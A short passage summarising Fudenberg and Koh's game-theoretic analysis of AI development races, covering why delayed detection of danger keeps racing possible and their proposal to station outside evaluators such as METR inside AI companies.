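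Even a true and believed warning does not guarantee a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh find that when detection is delayed, racing always remains a possible outcome, since a firm that expects its rival to race may do best to race as well. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, although the firms in their model care only about profits. A slowdown would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

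Firms can shorten the delay by revealing their progress before they deploy a system. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to track internal research and name the evaluation group METR as an example. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing, each government would also have to trust the evaluators stationed in the other country's laboratories.
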